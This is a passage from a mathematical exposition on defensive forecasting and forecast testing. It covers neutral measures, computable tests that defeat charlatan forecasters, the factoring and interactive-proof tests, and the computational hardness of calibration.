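A time limit removes this difficulty. Forecaster can list the polynomial-time strategies by pairing every program with every whole number c and stopping the program after c·nᶜ steps in round n. If the program has not finished by then, its stake is zero, so every entry on the list produces a stake in every round. Every polynomial-time strategy appears on the list with a large enough c. To keep the stakes continuous, Forecaster can have each program compute its stake at a finite number of prices and join these points with straight lines. Logical inductors use a similar list of polynomial-time traders.

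The forecaster built from this mixture limits every polynomial-time strategy of this kind, but it is slow. In round 100, an entry with c = 5 may take 50 billion steps, and one with c = 10 may take a billion trillion. Since the forecaster has to include entries with larger and larger c, its running time eventually exceeds every polynomial.

A deterministic polynomial-time forecaster cannot guard against every polynomial-time bettor, because one such bettor runs the forecaster's own program and needs only slightly more time than the forecaster. The argument is less direct for a randomized forecaster, because 100 coin tosses have 2¹⁰⁰ possible results, too many for the bettor to go through. However, a bettor who may also toss coins can estimate the average forecast by running the program many times.

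Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, found a similar relation for tests that judge a forecaster's record after the outcomes are known. For any time limit on forecasters, they constructed a test that takes longer than the limit by a polynomial factor. The test has a high probability of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, but on one sequence of outcomes it eventually fails every forecaster who keeps to the limit.

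Their sequence takes the forecasters in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. On each turn, the outcome is one that the forecaster gives a probability of at most 1/2. After ten turns, a forecaster has therefore given the actual outcomes a combined probability of at most 1/1,024. Forecaster 3, for example, has its tenth turn in round 69.

Even with no limit on computing time, some sequences defeat every computable forecaster. No program can produce such a sequence, because the same program could be used to forecast it perfectly. According to *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster is badly calibrated. Dawid replied that these sequences must be rare, because every computable probability model gives them a total probability of zero.

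*Failure of Calibration is Typical* disputes this by showing that such sequences are typical when rarity is measured with topology instead of probability. Roughly, anyone who may interrupt a sequence repeatedly, adding as many outcomes as they like each time, can make every computable forecaster fail. Dawid's answer is more relevant if the weather follows some computable law of chance, however complicated, but it helps little if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

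### Levin's neutral measure

Levin found a way to include every test in a single mixture. He required each program only to produce lower bounds that rise towards the score its test gives to a sequence of outcomes, not to compute the score itself.

This makes programs that run forever harmless, because if a program never produces another bound, its last one stands. A master program can work through all programs and hold back any increase that would push an average score above 1, the limit for Levin's tests. It can add up the scores with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Gács proved that a universal test exists, meaning one whose score is at least a fixed fraction of any other test's score. *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) extends such universal tests and the corresponding betting strategies to imprecise probabilities, where a forecast can be a range.

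By Levin's lemma, there is a probability model P, called a neutral measure, under which no sequence scores more than 1 on the universal test. The forecaster gives each event its probability under P, given the outcomes so far. No computable continuous strategy that avoids debt can then increase its capital without limit, whatever the outcomes.

However, no program can compute a neutral measure. Day and Miller's *Randomness for Non-Computable Measures* shows how to build a bad sequence for any P that a program can compute. Each step adds two outcomes to the sequence. P gives at least one of the four possible continuations no more than a quarter of the probability of the sequence so far. The program that builds the sequence works with approximate probabilities, so it may miss this continuation, but it can always pick one that keeps the probability after i steps at or below 1/2ⁱ. After 20 steps,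 a bettor who put everything on this sequence would have multiplied the money at least a millionfold.

The same construction fails against a neutral measure because the measure's probabilities are real numbers, which a program can only read through approximations. Given different approximations to the same number, the program can produce different sequences. Day and Miller found that for every way of writing down a neutral measure, some sequence is nonrandom according to tests that use that version, but no sequence is nonrandom for every version. The universal test counts only faults that do not depend on how the measure is written down. K29 similarly avoids detection near 0.5, where a continuous bettor cannot separate forecasts that are almost equal.

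They also proved that every written version of a neutral measure contains information that some other version lacks. A computable measure has a version that a program can produce without any extra information, so no neutral measure is computable. Vovk mentions an earlier result by Gács that when the outcome is a whole number or infinity, no program can even approximate a neutral measure from one side, by producing only lower bounds or only upper bounds.

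No program can find a neutral measure on its own, but a program with an oracle for the halting problem could. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. Day and Miller show that some weaker oracles would be enough.

Neutral measures also forecast computable sequences well, because they give every such sequence a positive probability. If the outcomes follow a computable sequence, such as 0 and 1 alternating forever, the forecast probability of the actual next outcome converges to 1. Surprisingly, a neutral measure also gives a positive probability to at least one sequence that passes every computable test for fair coin tosses.

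### A computable test that no computable forecaster can pass

In related work, economists have studied whether a test can distinguish an expert who knows the true probabilities from a charlatan who knows nothing. Earlier results showed that a charlatan who randomizes can pass any test that has to reject within a finite time, uses only the forecasts actually made, and rarely rejects a true expert. The charlatan passes with high probability, whatever the outcomes.

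In a simple example from Hu and Shmaya, the forecaster gets a penalty point if the outcome is on the other side of 0.5 from the forecast, and a credit otherwise. After enough rounds, the test rejects the forecaster if penalties exceed credits by more than a chosen fraction of the rounds. A charlatan can pass by randomizing between forecasts of 1/4 and 3/4.

Let L be the excess of penalties over credits for low forecasts and H the excess for high forecasts, each counted as zero if negative. The charlatan announces 1/4 with probability H/(H + L), and 3/4 otherwise. Suppose H = 6 and L = 2, so the charlatan announces 1/4 with probability 3/4. If it rains, L rises by 1 with probability 3/4 and H falls by 1 with probability 1/4. The average change in H² + L² is

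(3/4)(2 × 2 + 1) + (1/4)(−2 × 6 + 1) = 1.

If it stays dry, the average change is also 1. The sum of squares therefore grows only about as fast as the number of rounds, as in the proof for K29, and the excess penalties grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

Hu and Shmaya then asked what happens if both the test and the charlatan's method have to be computable. They argue that a test is like a contract, so there should be a definite procedure for checking whether the forecaster has broken it. They found that for any ε > 0, some computable test has two properties:

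- It passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities with probability greater than 1 − ε.
- For every computable forecaster, including randomized ones, there is some computable process of outcomes on which the test rejects the forecaster with probability greater than 1 − ε.

The test combines a separate test for every program. Suppose ε is 0.05. For program 1, the test simulates 12 rounds of forecasts and looks for a sequence of 12 outcomes to which the program assigns a low probability. There are 4,096 such sequences of outcomes, so at least one has an average probability of at most 1/4,096 over the program's coin tosses. The test rejects a forecaster if this sequence occurs and the forecasts gave it a probability below 0.0125. If Reality produces the sequence, program 1 has at most about a 2 percent chance of passing. A true expert has less than a 1.25 percent chance of failing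 this part of the test. The threshold halves for each later program, so the expert's total risk of failing stays below 5 percent.

Some of the simulations never finish, so the test cannot run them one after another. It gives every program a little more running time as the rounds go by. When a program's simulation finishes, perhaps long after its 12 or more rounds are over, the test checks the record for the bad sequence. If a simulation never finishes, the program is not a valid forecaster, so the test doesn't need to reject it. The test can even run in polynomial time if it postpones its decisions further.

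This is consistent with the theorem for single strategies, even though there is only one test, it is computable, and Ville showed how to turn tests into bets. The corresponding bettor would have to put money on program 1's bad sequence during the first 12 rounds, possibly before the simulation has finished. A program can carry out the test, because the test can wait for the simulation's result, but it cannot compute the stakes, which the bettor must set at once. Defensive forecasting still guarantees that safe forecasts exist, but a computable forecaster has no way to find them all.

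A second theorem by Hu and Shmaya shows that an oracle for the halting problem gives the forecaster the extra power it needs. With the oracle, a forecaster can pass any computable test that rarely rejects true experts, with almost the same probability as a true expert, whatever the outcomes. If the test had to end by a fixed round, the forecaster would not need the oracle, because a program could search a finite set of forecasting plans, with probabilities on a fine grid, until it found one that worked against every possible sequence. With an open-ended test, the first forecast must be compatible with a successful plan up to every later round, and checking this requires the oracle.

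The same relation holds at higher levels. If the test may also use an oracle for the halting problem, some test defeats every forecaster who has only that oracle. To pass all such tests, a forecaster would need a stronger oracle, one that solves the halting problem for programs that use the first.

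## Tests that are cheap to run and hard to pass

A program can find a way to pass a test with a fixed end date by searching through forecasting plans, but the search can take impossibly long. The amount of computing a charlatan needs depends on the test, and some of the tests that require the most take very little time to run.

### Sandroni's theorem

The search always succeeds because of a theorem in Sandroni's *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003). Suppose a test passes or fails a forecaster based on a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes, and an expert who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then some randomizing forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes also passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

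In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) explain the theorem with a test that lasts a single day. If the test may fail a correct expert at most 5 percent of the time (ε = 5 percent), it has to pass a forecast of 50 percent whether or not it rains, because otherwise it would fail a correct expert half the time. A charlatan can therefore pass by announcing 50 percent.

This no longer works over ten days. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day can fail the test on up to 51 of the 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. The charlatan has to choose forecasts at random so that, whichever sequence occurs, only a few of the possible choices would fail.

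The proof uses much the same minimax argument as the proof for randomized forecasts. A charlatan who knew Reality's probabilities could announce them and pass as often as a true expert, and by the minimax theorem the charlatan can do as well without knowing them. Vovk and Shafer derive Sandroni's theorem from their own result, apart from technicalities.

Keeping the test secret does not help if the charlatan knows the probability of facing each test, because a random mixture of such tests is itself a test that experts pass. The charlatan does need to know these probabilities, because Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that no charlatan can guarantee any fixed positive chance of passing whichever such test is used.

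Some tests are easy for a charlatan to pass. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes one that a forecaster passes if the actual outcomes were more likely under the forecasts than under a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin and the test lasts ten days, so each sequence has a benchmark probability of 1/1,024. The charlatan picks one sequence at random, rules it out, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. Whatever sequence Reality has chosen in advance, the charlatan has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ruling it out and failing. The forecasts take almost no work to compute, since they are all 50 percent once the outcomes differ from the excluded sequence.

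Sandroni's theorem guarantees that some way of drawing a forecasting rule at random will pass the test, but it does not limit the computation needed to find it. In a ten-day test with forecasts in steps of 10 percent, a rule has to choose one of 11 forecasts after each of 1,023 possible histories, so the number of possible rules has more than a thousand digits.

### The factoring test

In a 2009 *Econometrica* paper, Fortnow and Vohra asked what happens if the charlatan's computing time is limited. Their first test, described earlier, needs slightly more computing time than the forecasters it is designed to catch.

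The running time of their second test grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes, yet the test can defeat forecasters that have far more computing time. It relies on the fact that multiplying prime numbers is easy, while factoring, or recovering the primes from their product, seems to be hard.

The test reads the outcomes as binary digits, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The first days spell out a number m, and the later ones spell out a list of proposed prime factors, largest first. (The full version also states how many times each prime occurs.) After the last day, the test takes three steps:

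1. Check whether the proposed factors are prime and multiply to m. If not, pass the forecaster.
2. If they are correct, take the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the digits of the factors as they appeared, and multiply them together.
3. Pass the forecaster if the result is at least ε, and fail the forecaster otherwise.

For example, 15 is 1111 in binary, and its prime factors 5 and 3 are 101 and 011. If the outcomes over ten days are 1111101011, the factorization is correct, so the test uses the forecasts for the last six days. The table shows the chance of rain that three forecasters announced, with ε set at 0.05.

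| Day | Outcome | Says 50% every day | Guesses the 5, then divides | Factors 15 on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability given to the factors | | 0.016 | 0.091 | 0.53 |
| Result | | fail | pass | pass |

The second forecaster waits until the 5 appears, then divides 15 by 5 to predict the remaining digits. This is enough to pass here because the first factor has only three digits to guess, but guessing a thousand would be hopeless.

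An expert who knows the true probabilities rarely fails the test. Suppose the outcomes of the first days encode the number m, and let q be the true probability that the correct factors will follow. If q is at least ε, the expert always passes. If q is less than ε, the expert fails only if the correct factors follow, which happens with probability q. Each number has only one correct list of factors, so the expert's total probability of failing is below ε.

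A charlatan who passes on every sequence, however, must be able to factor. Anyone who wants the factors of m can enter its digits into the charlatan's program as the first outcomes. They then draw each new digit at random with the forecast probability and enter it as the next outcome, until the list of factors is complete. The charlatan would pass if Reality produced the correct factors, so the forecasts must give those factors a probability of at least ε. With ε = 0.05, drawing them therefore takes at most 20 attempts on average, and each attempt is quick to check. Fortnow and Vohra give this argument for forecasters who do not randomize and note that it extends to those who do.

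A program that can factor passes this test easily. It reads m and predicts the digits of m's factors with certainty. If the outcomes are anything other than those digits, the test passes every forecaster. Passing therefore shows that a program can factor, but not that it can forecast the weather.

Reality can make the test hard without a fast factoring program by choosing two large primes at random, multiplying them, spelling out the product and only then revealing the primes. A charlatan who passes against this Reality can factor products of large primes on average, which would break many encryption systems. Fortnow and Vohra considered a fast factoring program unlikely, but nobody has proved that none exists.

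Hu and Shmaya point out that every calibration test in the literature can be passed in polynomial time without any knowledge. Fortnow and Vohra therefore go too far, for commonly used tests, when they suggest that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting algorithms. The factoring test shows that some other fast tests cannot be passed this way.

### A test that requires solving even harder problems

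Fortnow and Vohra's third test also runs in linear time, but to pass it a charlatan has to solve problems that are thought to be much harder than factoring. These belong to PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. One example is deciding which player can force a win in certain games on very large boards.

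The test is based on interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a claim is true. The verifier asks random questions and is very likely to catch a prover who defends a false claim. Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, found an interactive proof for every problem in PSPACE. In Shamir's proofs, if the claim is true, then for nearly every series of questions, exactly one series of replies convinces the verifier.

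The test reads the outcomes as a record of such a conversation, containing a claim followed by the replies and questions in turn. It fails the forecaster if all of the following are true:

- The conversation would convince the verifier.
- The forecasts gave each question that came up a probability of at most 1/√q, where q is the number of questions the verifier could have asked.
- The forecasts gave the replies a combined probability of at most 1/n, where n is the length of the claim.

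An expert is safe for much the same reason as before. After nearly all series of questions, only one series of replies would convince the verifier, and if the expert gave those replies a probability of at most 1/n, they rarely occur. The condition on the questions protects the expert when Reality favours the few series of questions that allow several convincing replies. The expert knows that Reality favours these questions and gives them a high probability, so the expert does not fail the test.

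A charlatan who passes the test can replace the prover. Suppose Reality asks random questions and gives an honest prover's replies. The first two conditions for failing are then nearly always met, so to pass, the charlatan must give the correct replies a probability above 1/n. Someone who draws replies at random from these forecasts will convince the verifier about once in n attempts if the claim is true and almost never if it is false, which is enough to tell true claims from false ones. However, Reality must be able to play the prover, whereas in the version with two primes it only has to multiply.

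### Checking afterwards and betting beforehand

These results seem to conflict with defensive forecasting. Ville's theorem turns any test into a betting strategy, and K29 needs only about ten evaluations of Skeptic's stake to find a forecast. So it might seem that a forecaster could pass the factoring test with little computing by turning it into a Skeptic and defending against it.

The flaw is that the Skeptic takes a lot of computation to run. The bettor that corresponds to the factoring test waits until the first four days have encoded 15 in binary, then puts all its capital on rain for day 5, because 5 begins with a 1 in binary. It then bets everything on a dry day 6, and continues this way through the binary digits of 5 and 3. Each successful bet divides the capital by the probability that Forecaster gave to the outcome. If the correct factors appear, the final capital is 1 divided by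 the probability in the table: 64 against the first forecaster, 11 against the second and 1.9 against the third. It exceeds 20 exactly when the forecaster fails the test.

The test and the bettor thus reach the same verdict, but the bettor needs the factors earlier. It has to choose a stake before day 5, when only the 15 has appeared, so it must factor 15 itself. The test runs after day 10, when the outcomes also include 5 and 3, so it only has to check them. Defending against this bettor takes very few evaluations of its stake, but even the first one requires factoring.

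If Forecaster can run this bettor, the defence works as usual. The bettor buys at every price on day 5, so the safe forecast is 1. It sells at every price on day 6, so the safe forecast is 0. The forecasts for days 5 to 10 are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which Forecaster has copied from the bettor's stakes.

If no polynomial-time program can factor, no polynomial-time continuous betting strategy can replace the linear-time factoring test. Suppose some such strategy multiplied its money at least 20-fold whenever a forecaster failed the test. Forecaster could defend against it in polynomial time, apart from negligible rounding errors, and would then pass the test on every sequence. But a forecaster who always passes can be used to factor any number, so this would give a polynomial-time factoring program.

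Ville's theorem still holds, because it doesn't limit the bettor's computing time. Hu and Shmaya's test has a more extreme form of the same gap, since no program can compute the corresponding bettor's stakes. So a forecaster that no polynomial-time bettor can exploit may still fail a polynomial-time test. If large products are hard to factor, a forecaster who gives 50 percent for most digits of an unknown prime may lose nothing to any fast bettor and still fail such a test as soon as the prime appears.

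### When Reality is a fast program

In Fortnow and Vohra's results, only the forecaster and the test have limited computing time. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, also limited Reality's computing time and reached the opposite conclusion. If a polynomial-time program produces the outcomes, then for every polynomial-time test that true experts pass with high probability, some polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing about Reality also passes with high probability.

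If products of two primes are hard to factor, the theorem cannot apply to the Reality that multiplies two secret primes. That Reality is also fast, but it knows the primes in advance, while the forecaster sees only their product, so no fast forecaster can pass the factoring test against it. The theorem is therefore most naturally read as requiring Reality's program to compute the probability of each outcome from the public record.

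With that restriction, the factoring test no longer works. Reality cannot present a hard-to-factor product and then reliably follow it with the factors, because it would have to factor the product too. Reality's own program is also always a fast way to make the expert's forecasts, and Chung and colleagues show that a charlatan can pass without knowing which program this is.

Which result applies to a real forecaster depends on where the outcomes come from. The factoring test is a good model if the outcomes are parts of an encrypted message, because the sender has a secret that is hard to recover from the record. It is a good model for weather only if the rainfall record determines the next outcomes in a way that is hard to compute, as a product determines its prime factors. There is no obvious reason to expect this of rain, even though rain also depends on facts missing from the record, such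 as air currents at high altitude.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a good forecaster relative to a limited class of tests. Cases come from a fixed distribution. Each test takes a case and an outcome, which is either the real one or one drawn at random using the predictor's probability for that case, and accepts or rejects the pair. A predictor meets the standard if every test in the class accepts real and simulated outcomes at rates that differ by at most ε. For example, if a test accepts only windy days with rain, and these are 30 percent of the real cases and 32 percent of the simulated ones, the rates differ by 0.02.

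### Tests that escape Sandroni's theorem

Some tests can catch even a charlatan with unlimited computing power, because they do not meet the conditions of Sandroni's theorem. Running a test for longer is not enough, since Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a charlatan can pass even an open-ended test if it uses only the forecasts actually made and rarely rejects an expert. But if there is a separate test for each possible length, the charlatan needs to know the length, and Chang and Lyuu (2007) showed in *Efficient Testing of Forecasts* that Sandroni's result does not apply when it is unknown.

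Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, combines an infinite horizon with a prior, which here means the tester's own probabilities for the different laws that might govern the outcomes. The tester uses the prior to make forecasts and updates them as outcomes arrive. The expert passes if two conditions hold in the long run:

- The expert's forecasts make the actual outcomes more likely than the tester's forecasts do.
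- The expert's forecasts remain different enough from the tester's that the squared differences add up to infinity.

Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and the tester considers every bias equally likely, so the tester's forecasts follow Laplace's rule. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, an expert announces 0.7 every time. After t tosses, the tester's forecast is typically off by about √(0.21/t), or 0.046 after 100 tosses, so the squared difference is about 0.21/t. The squared differences add up to only about 3 after a million tosses, but their sum grows without limit, so the expert passes.

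A charlatan who copies the tester's forecasts violates the second condition. If the charlatan's forecasts differ enough to satisfy it, they will almost certainly do worse than the tester's on the first condition, according to the tester's prior. Stewart proved that every strategy a charlatan could use fails with probability 1 under that prior.

The theorem does not apply to this test because the test does not pass experts under every possible law. If the outcomes follow the tester's own forecasts exactly, an expert announces the same probabilities and fails, although the tester does not need an expert in that case. The minimax argument guarantees a charlatan only the chance of passing that an expert has under the worst law, which is zero here.

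This protection has two limitations. No finite number of tosses makes the verdict final, and the protection depends on the prior being wide enough. If the tester thinks only two laws are possible and gives each a probability of one half, a charlatan can pick one of them and pass about half the time.

Pomatto showed that a finite test can also work if everyone agrees that the true law belongs to a restricted set and the test rejects any forecast outside it. Such a test exists exactly when some prior over the set produces an average law that is far enough from every law in the set. Coins with a fixed but unknown bias meet this condition, because the frequency of heads settles at a known value for any single coin but could settle anywhere under the average law. The restriction also blocks the charlatan who ruled out one random sequence, because no coin with a fixed bias between 0 and 1 gives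 any sequence zero probability.

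## What each forecast costs to compute

In every round, a defensive forecaster computes Skeptic's stake at a given price and searches for a price at which Skeptic cannot gain. Computing the stake is infeasible for the bettor that corresponds to the factoring test. It is easy for K29's Skeptic, so the amount of computation depends on how many prices the search has to try and how much of the past each stake calculation uses.

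### Yes-or-no events

With two outcomes, Forecaster can search by bisection (repeated halving), as K29 does. Perdomo and Recht count about log₂(1/e) evaluations of Skeptic's function S to bring the stake within e of zero, but Forecaster needs more if S is steep. S is a sum of one kernel value per past round, so after 10,000 rounds it can be 10,000 times as steep as the kernel. The kernel for smooth calibration has a slope of at most 1. With that kernel, twenty halvings narrow the forecast to an interval about a millionth wide, across which S changes by at most 10,000/2²⁰, or about 0.01.

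A stake of 0.01 instead of zero lets Skeptic gain up to 0.01 in a round. In the proof of the square-root guarantee, this adds at most 0.02 per round to a squared length that can already grow by 4/3. After 10,000 rounds, the bound on the smooth calibration error rises from 163.3 to 164.5. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a constant tolerance for the stake is enough to keep the error growing no faster than √T, although Perdomo and Recht ask for one that shrinks over time.

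The past is the larger expense. In round t, each evaluation of S adds up t − 1 kernel values. With 20 evaluations per round, 10,000 rounds take

20 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9,999) = 20 × 49,995,000 = 999,900,000

kernel evaluations, or about a billion. A computer that does 100 million of them per second would finish in ten seconds. A million rounds would take 10,000 times as long, or about 28 hours, and Forecaster would have to store every past forecast, object and outcome.

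If the kernel comes from a finite number of features, Forecaster can avoid revisiting past rounds by storing one running total per feature, which is the list V from the proof of the square-root guarantee. With d features, computing a stake from V takes about d multiplications in any round. For 100 features, the 10,000 rounds take about 20 million multiplications.

A version of K29 that checks the forecasts through 100 windows has 100 features, one per window. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, so no finite set of totals reproduces it exactly. Windows become impractical when a forecast depends on many inputs. For example, ten weather readings, each divided into ten ranges, have ten billion combinations. A kernel compares two situations directly, without listing the combinations.

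Sharp calibration of yes-or-no forecasts can take even less computation if Forecaster may randomize. Foster and Hart describe a method that stores only the average past error at each point of a grid. If the average error is zero at some point, Forecaster announces that point. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring points whose errors have opposite signs and picks one at random, with probabilities that make the errors cancel on average. Suppose events happened 6 percentage points more often than forecast at 0.3, and 2 points less often at 0.4. Forecaster then announces 0.3 with probability 1/4 and 0.4 with probability 3/4. In the long run, the expected calibration error is at most half the grid spacing, or 0.05 here, and no method can guarantee less on that grid.

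### Many outcomes

If the outcome can be sun, cloud or rain, the stake S(p) is a list of three numbers, one for each kind of ticket. Skeptic gains S(p)·(y − p), where y is the list with a 1 for the actual outcome and a 0 for each of the others. To find a safe forecast, Foster and Hart add S(p) to p, which raises the prices of the tickets Skeptic buys and lowers the prices of those it sells, and then move to the nearest valid forecast. If the result is p again, then p is safe.

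For example, if Skeptic always buys 0.3 tickets on sun and 0.3 on cloud and sells 0.2 on rain, a forecast of 0.5 for sun, 0.5 for cloud and 0 for rain is safe. Adding the stakes to this forecast gives 0.8, 0.8 and −0.2, and the nearest valid forecast to those numbers is again 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

In general, finding such a fixed point is much harder than bisection. Bisection works on a line because the sign of S at the midpoint shows which half contains a safe forecast, but the stakes at one point in a triangle do not rule out half of the others. Forecaster could check a grid, but a grid with steps of 0.01 has 5,151 forecasts for three outcomes and more than 4 trillion for ten.

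Choosing the points differently does not avoid this growth. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that any method that can only evaluate the function needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for a rough approximation. This holds for randomized methods too. A forecaster might still do better by using the special form of the stakes used for calibration.

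### A fast forecaster would find Nash equilibria

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, gave strong evidence that no such shortcut exists. They considered deterministic forecasters and a form of smooth calibration that covers the set of forecasts with a mesh of small triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. This method splits each forecast's error among the corners of the triangle the forecast falls in, giving more to closer corners. The calibration error is the sum of the sizes of the errors at all the corners, divided by the number of rounds.

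The result uses two classes of problems, PPAD and RP. PPAD contains every problem that a polynomial-time program can translate into finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. RP contains the problems that a polynomial-time program with access to coin tosses can solve with at least an even chance of success and without ever accepting a wrong solution. Nobody has proved that PPAD is not contained in RP, but most researchers believe it because decades of work have produced no fast method for finding Nash equilibria.

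Suppose some algorithm could bring the calibration error down to a fixed power of ε on a mesh of size ε, for every ε, in a total time polynomial in the number of outcomes and in 1/ε. Hazan and Kakade proved that PPAD would then be contained in RP. They did so by using the forecaster to find an approximate equilibrium of any two-player game:

1. The forecaster announces a probability for every pair of actions that the two players might choose.
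2. Each player looks at the forecast of the other player's action and works out a smoothed best response, which is the average of the best responses to all the forecasts close to the announced one.
3. The program draws an action for each player from these responses, and the pair of actions is the outcome of the round.
4. After many rounds, the program picks one round at random, then picks a corner of the triangle that contains that round's forecast, favouring the closer corners.
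5. The smoothed best responses to the forecast at that corner are the approximate equilibrium.

Smoothing makes the responses change gradually, so all forecasts near a corner lead to nearly the same responses. On rounds with such forecasts, the outcome frequencies approximately match the responses to the corner's forecast. They also approximately match the forecast itself, because the forecaster is calibrated. The forecast is therefore close to the responses it causes, which makes it an approximate fixed point. Each player is then responding almost optimally to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

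In a penalty kick, the kicker scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. If the forecaster predicts that the goalkeeper will probably dive left, the kicker shoots right. If the forecaster also predicts that the kicker will probably shoot right, the goalkeeper dives right, which makes the first forecast wrong. The forecaster can stay calibrated only by forecasting close to 50 percent for both players, where each player's smoothed response is a mix of left and right. For example, if the smoothing covers forecasts within 10 percentage points and the forecast chance of a left dive is 52 percent, then 60 percent of the nearby forecasts favour shooting right, so the kicker shoots right 60 percent of the time. Anyone can solve this game by hand, but the same program would work for games with thousands of actions.

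The theorem concerns forecasts that combine many outcomes with high precision. Hazan and Kakade's bound on how much a player could still gain by deviating includes the term 22dε^(1/3), where d is the number of actions. To get this term below 0.1 for ten actions, ε has to be about one ten-billionth. Forecasting sun, cloud and rain to the nearest percent is still fast, since a program can search all 5,151 possible forecasts almost instantly.

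### What randomizing saves

The reduction works because the players respond to the exact forecast. If the forecaster draws the forecast at random and hides it until the players have moved, the players can respond only to the announced probabilities of the possible forecasts. The argument then no longer produces a Nash equilibrium.

Foster and Hart divide calibration methods into two kinds by what they compute in each round. Deterministic methods for continuous calibration need a fixed point every round. Randomized methods for sharp calibration can use the minimax theorem, which turns each round into a linear program that computers can solve in polynomial time. The unknowns are the probabilities of drawing each forecast on a grid. For each outcome, a constraint keeps Skeptic's average gain below a small limit. With three outcomes and grid steps of 0.1, there are 66 unknowns and three such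 constraints.

This saves less computation than it seems to, because the linear program takes time polynomial in the number of grid points, and there are over 4 trillion of them for ten outcomes and steps of 0.01. The forecasts that Forecaster draws from may also be far apart. If Forecaster wants to draw only from nearly identical forecasts, so that just the last few decimals are hidden, Foster and Hart's construction again needs a fixed point.

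Recent work avoids both the grid and the fixed point by looking for a distribution directly. The simplest case is an expected fixed point of a function φ, meaning a distribution over points whose average equals the average of their images under φ. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) points out that every function from a suitable set to itself has one, even if the function jumps. To find one approximately, start anywhere and apply φ over and over, so that each point is the image of the one before. Over the first K points, the average of φ(x) − x is

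(x₍K₊₁₎ − x₁)/K,

because all the intermediate points cancel. Suppose φ(x) is 1 when x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which is how Dawid's Reality responds to forecasts. This function has no fixed point, but starting from 0 the points alternate between 0 and 1. Giving each a probability of one half makes both averages 0.5.

Skeptic's gain depends on both the stake S(p) and the price p, so the forecaster needs to meet a related condition. It must find a distribution over forecasts p for which the average of S(p)·(z − p) is at most a small ε for every possible outcome z. This is an expected variational inequality. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) showed that such problems can be solved in polynomial time in general, unlike ordinary variational inequalities, which require a single point.

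Farina and Perdomo describe a simple method in which Forecaster tries out a price, moves it a little in the direction of Skeptic's stake, and repeats this many times before each forecast. It then draws the forecast at random from all the prices it tried. With several outcomes, Forecaster moves all their prices at once and, after each move, replaces them with the nearest valid forecast.

Suppose Skeptic again buys 0.2 tickets when the price is below 0.5 and sells 0.2 otherwise, and each step moves the price by a tenth of the stake. Starting from 0.45, the price goes to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51, then alternates between 0.49 and 0.51. Almost all the prices on a long list are these two, in equal numbers. Drawing the forecast at random from these two prices limits Skeptic's average gain to 0.002, whatever the outcome.

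This method becomes slow because K29's stakes can grow in proportion to the number of past rounds. The number of trial prices must then grow as the square of the round number to keep the same tolerance. Farina and Perdomo therefore use an ellipsoid method, which serves much the same purpose as bisection and needs only about log(1/ε) evaluations of the stake. The table shows how total computing time grows as the average error ε shrinks, and gives the time for ε = 0.01. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors polynomial in the number of dimensions.

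| Method | Limited number of features | Any kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the price step by step | 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) | 1/ε¹² (10²⁴) |
| Ellipsoid method | 1/ε² (10⁴) | 1/ε⁴ (10⁸) |

The method needs about 1/ε² rounds to reach an average error of ε, which is 10,000 rounds for the ε in the table. With a general kernel, computing each forecast also requires going back over the past rounds, so the number of rounds is squared in the table's lower right cell.

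The same method can forecast several quantities jointly. One of Farina and Perdomo's examples is rainfall in all 50 US states. Each day's forecast is a distribution over 51 possible rainfall patterns, and it passes tests of each state's average rainfall and of how rainfall in any two states varies together.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful, though. Farina and Perdomo scale the rainfall so that the squares of the 50 states' amounts add up to at most 1. If every state got equal rain, each amount would be at most 0.14 on this scale. If the weather readings and the test's weights each have length 1, the average error after 10,000 days (about 27 years) is at most 0.07, which is still half of that maximum.

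Randomizing does not make every version of the problem easy. Anagnostides and colleagues studied fixed sets, which are finite sets of points where each point is a weighted average of the images of points in the set. This condition must hold at every point, whereas an expected fixed point has to balance only on average. They proved that finding a fixed set is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, if the error has to be small relative to the number of points allowed. With about 1/ε points, applying the function repeatedly gives a set with error ε.

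### Calibration with many outcomes

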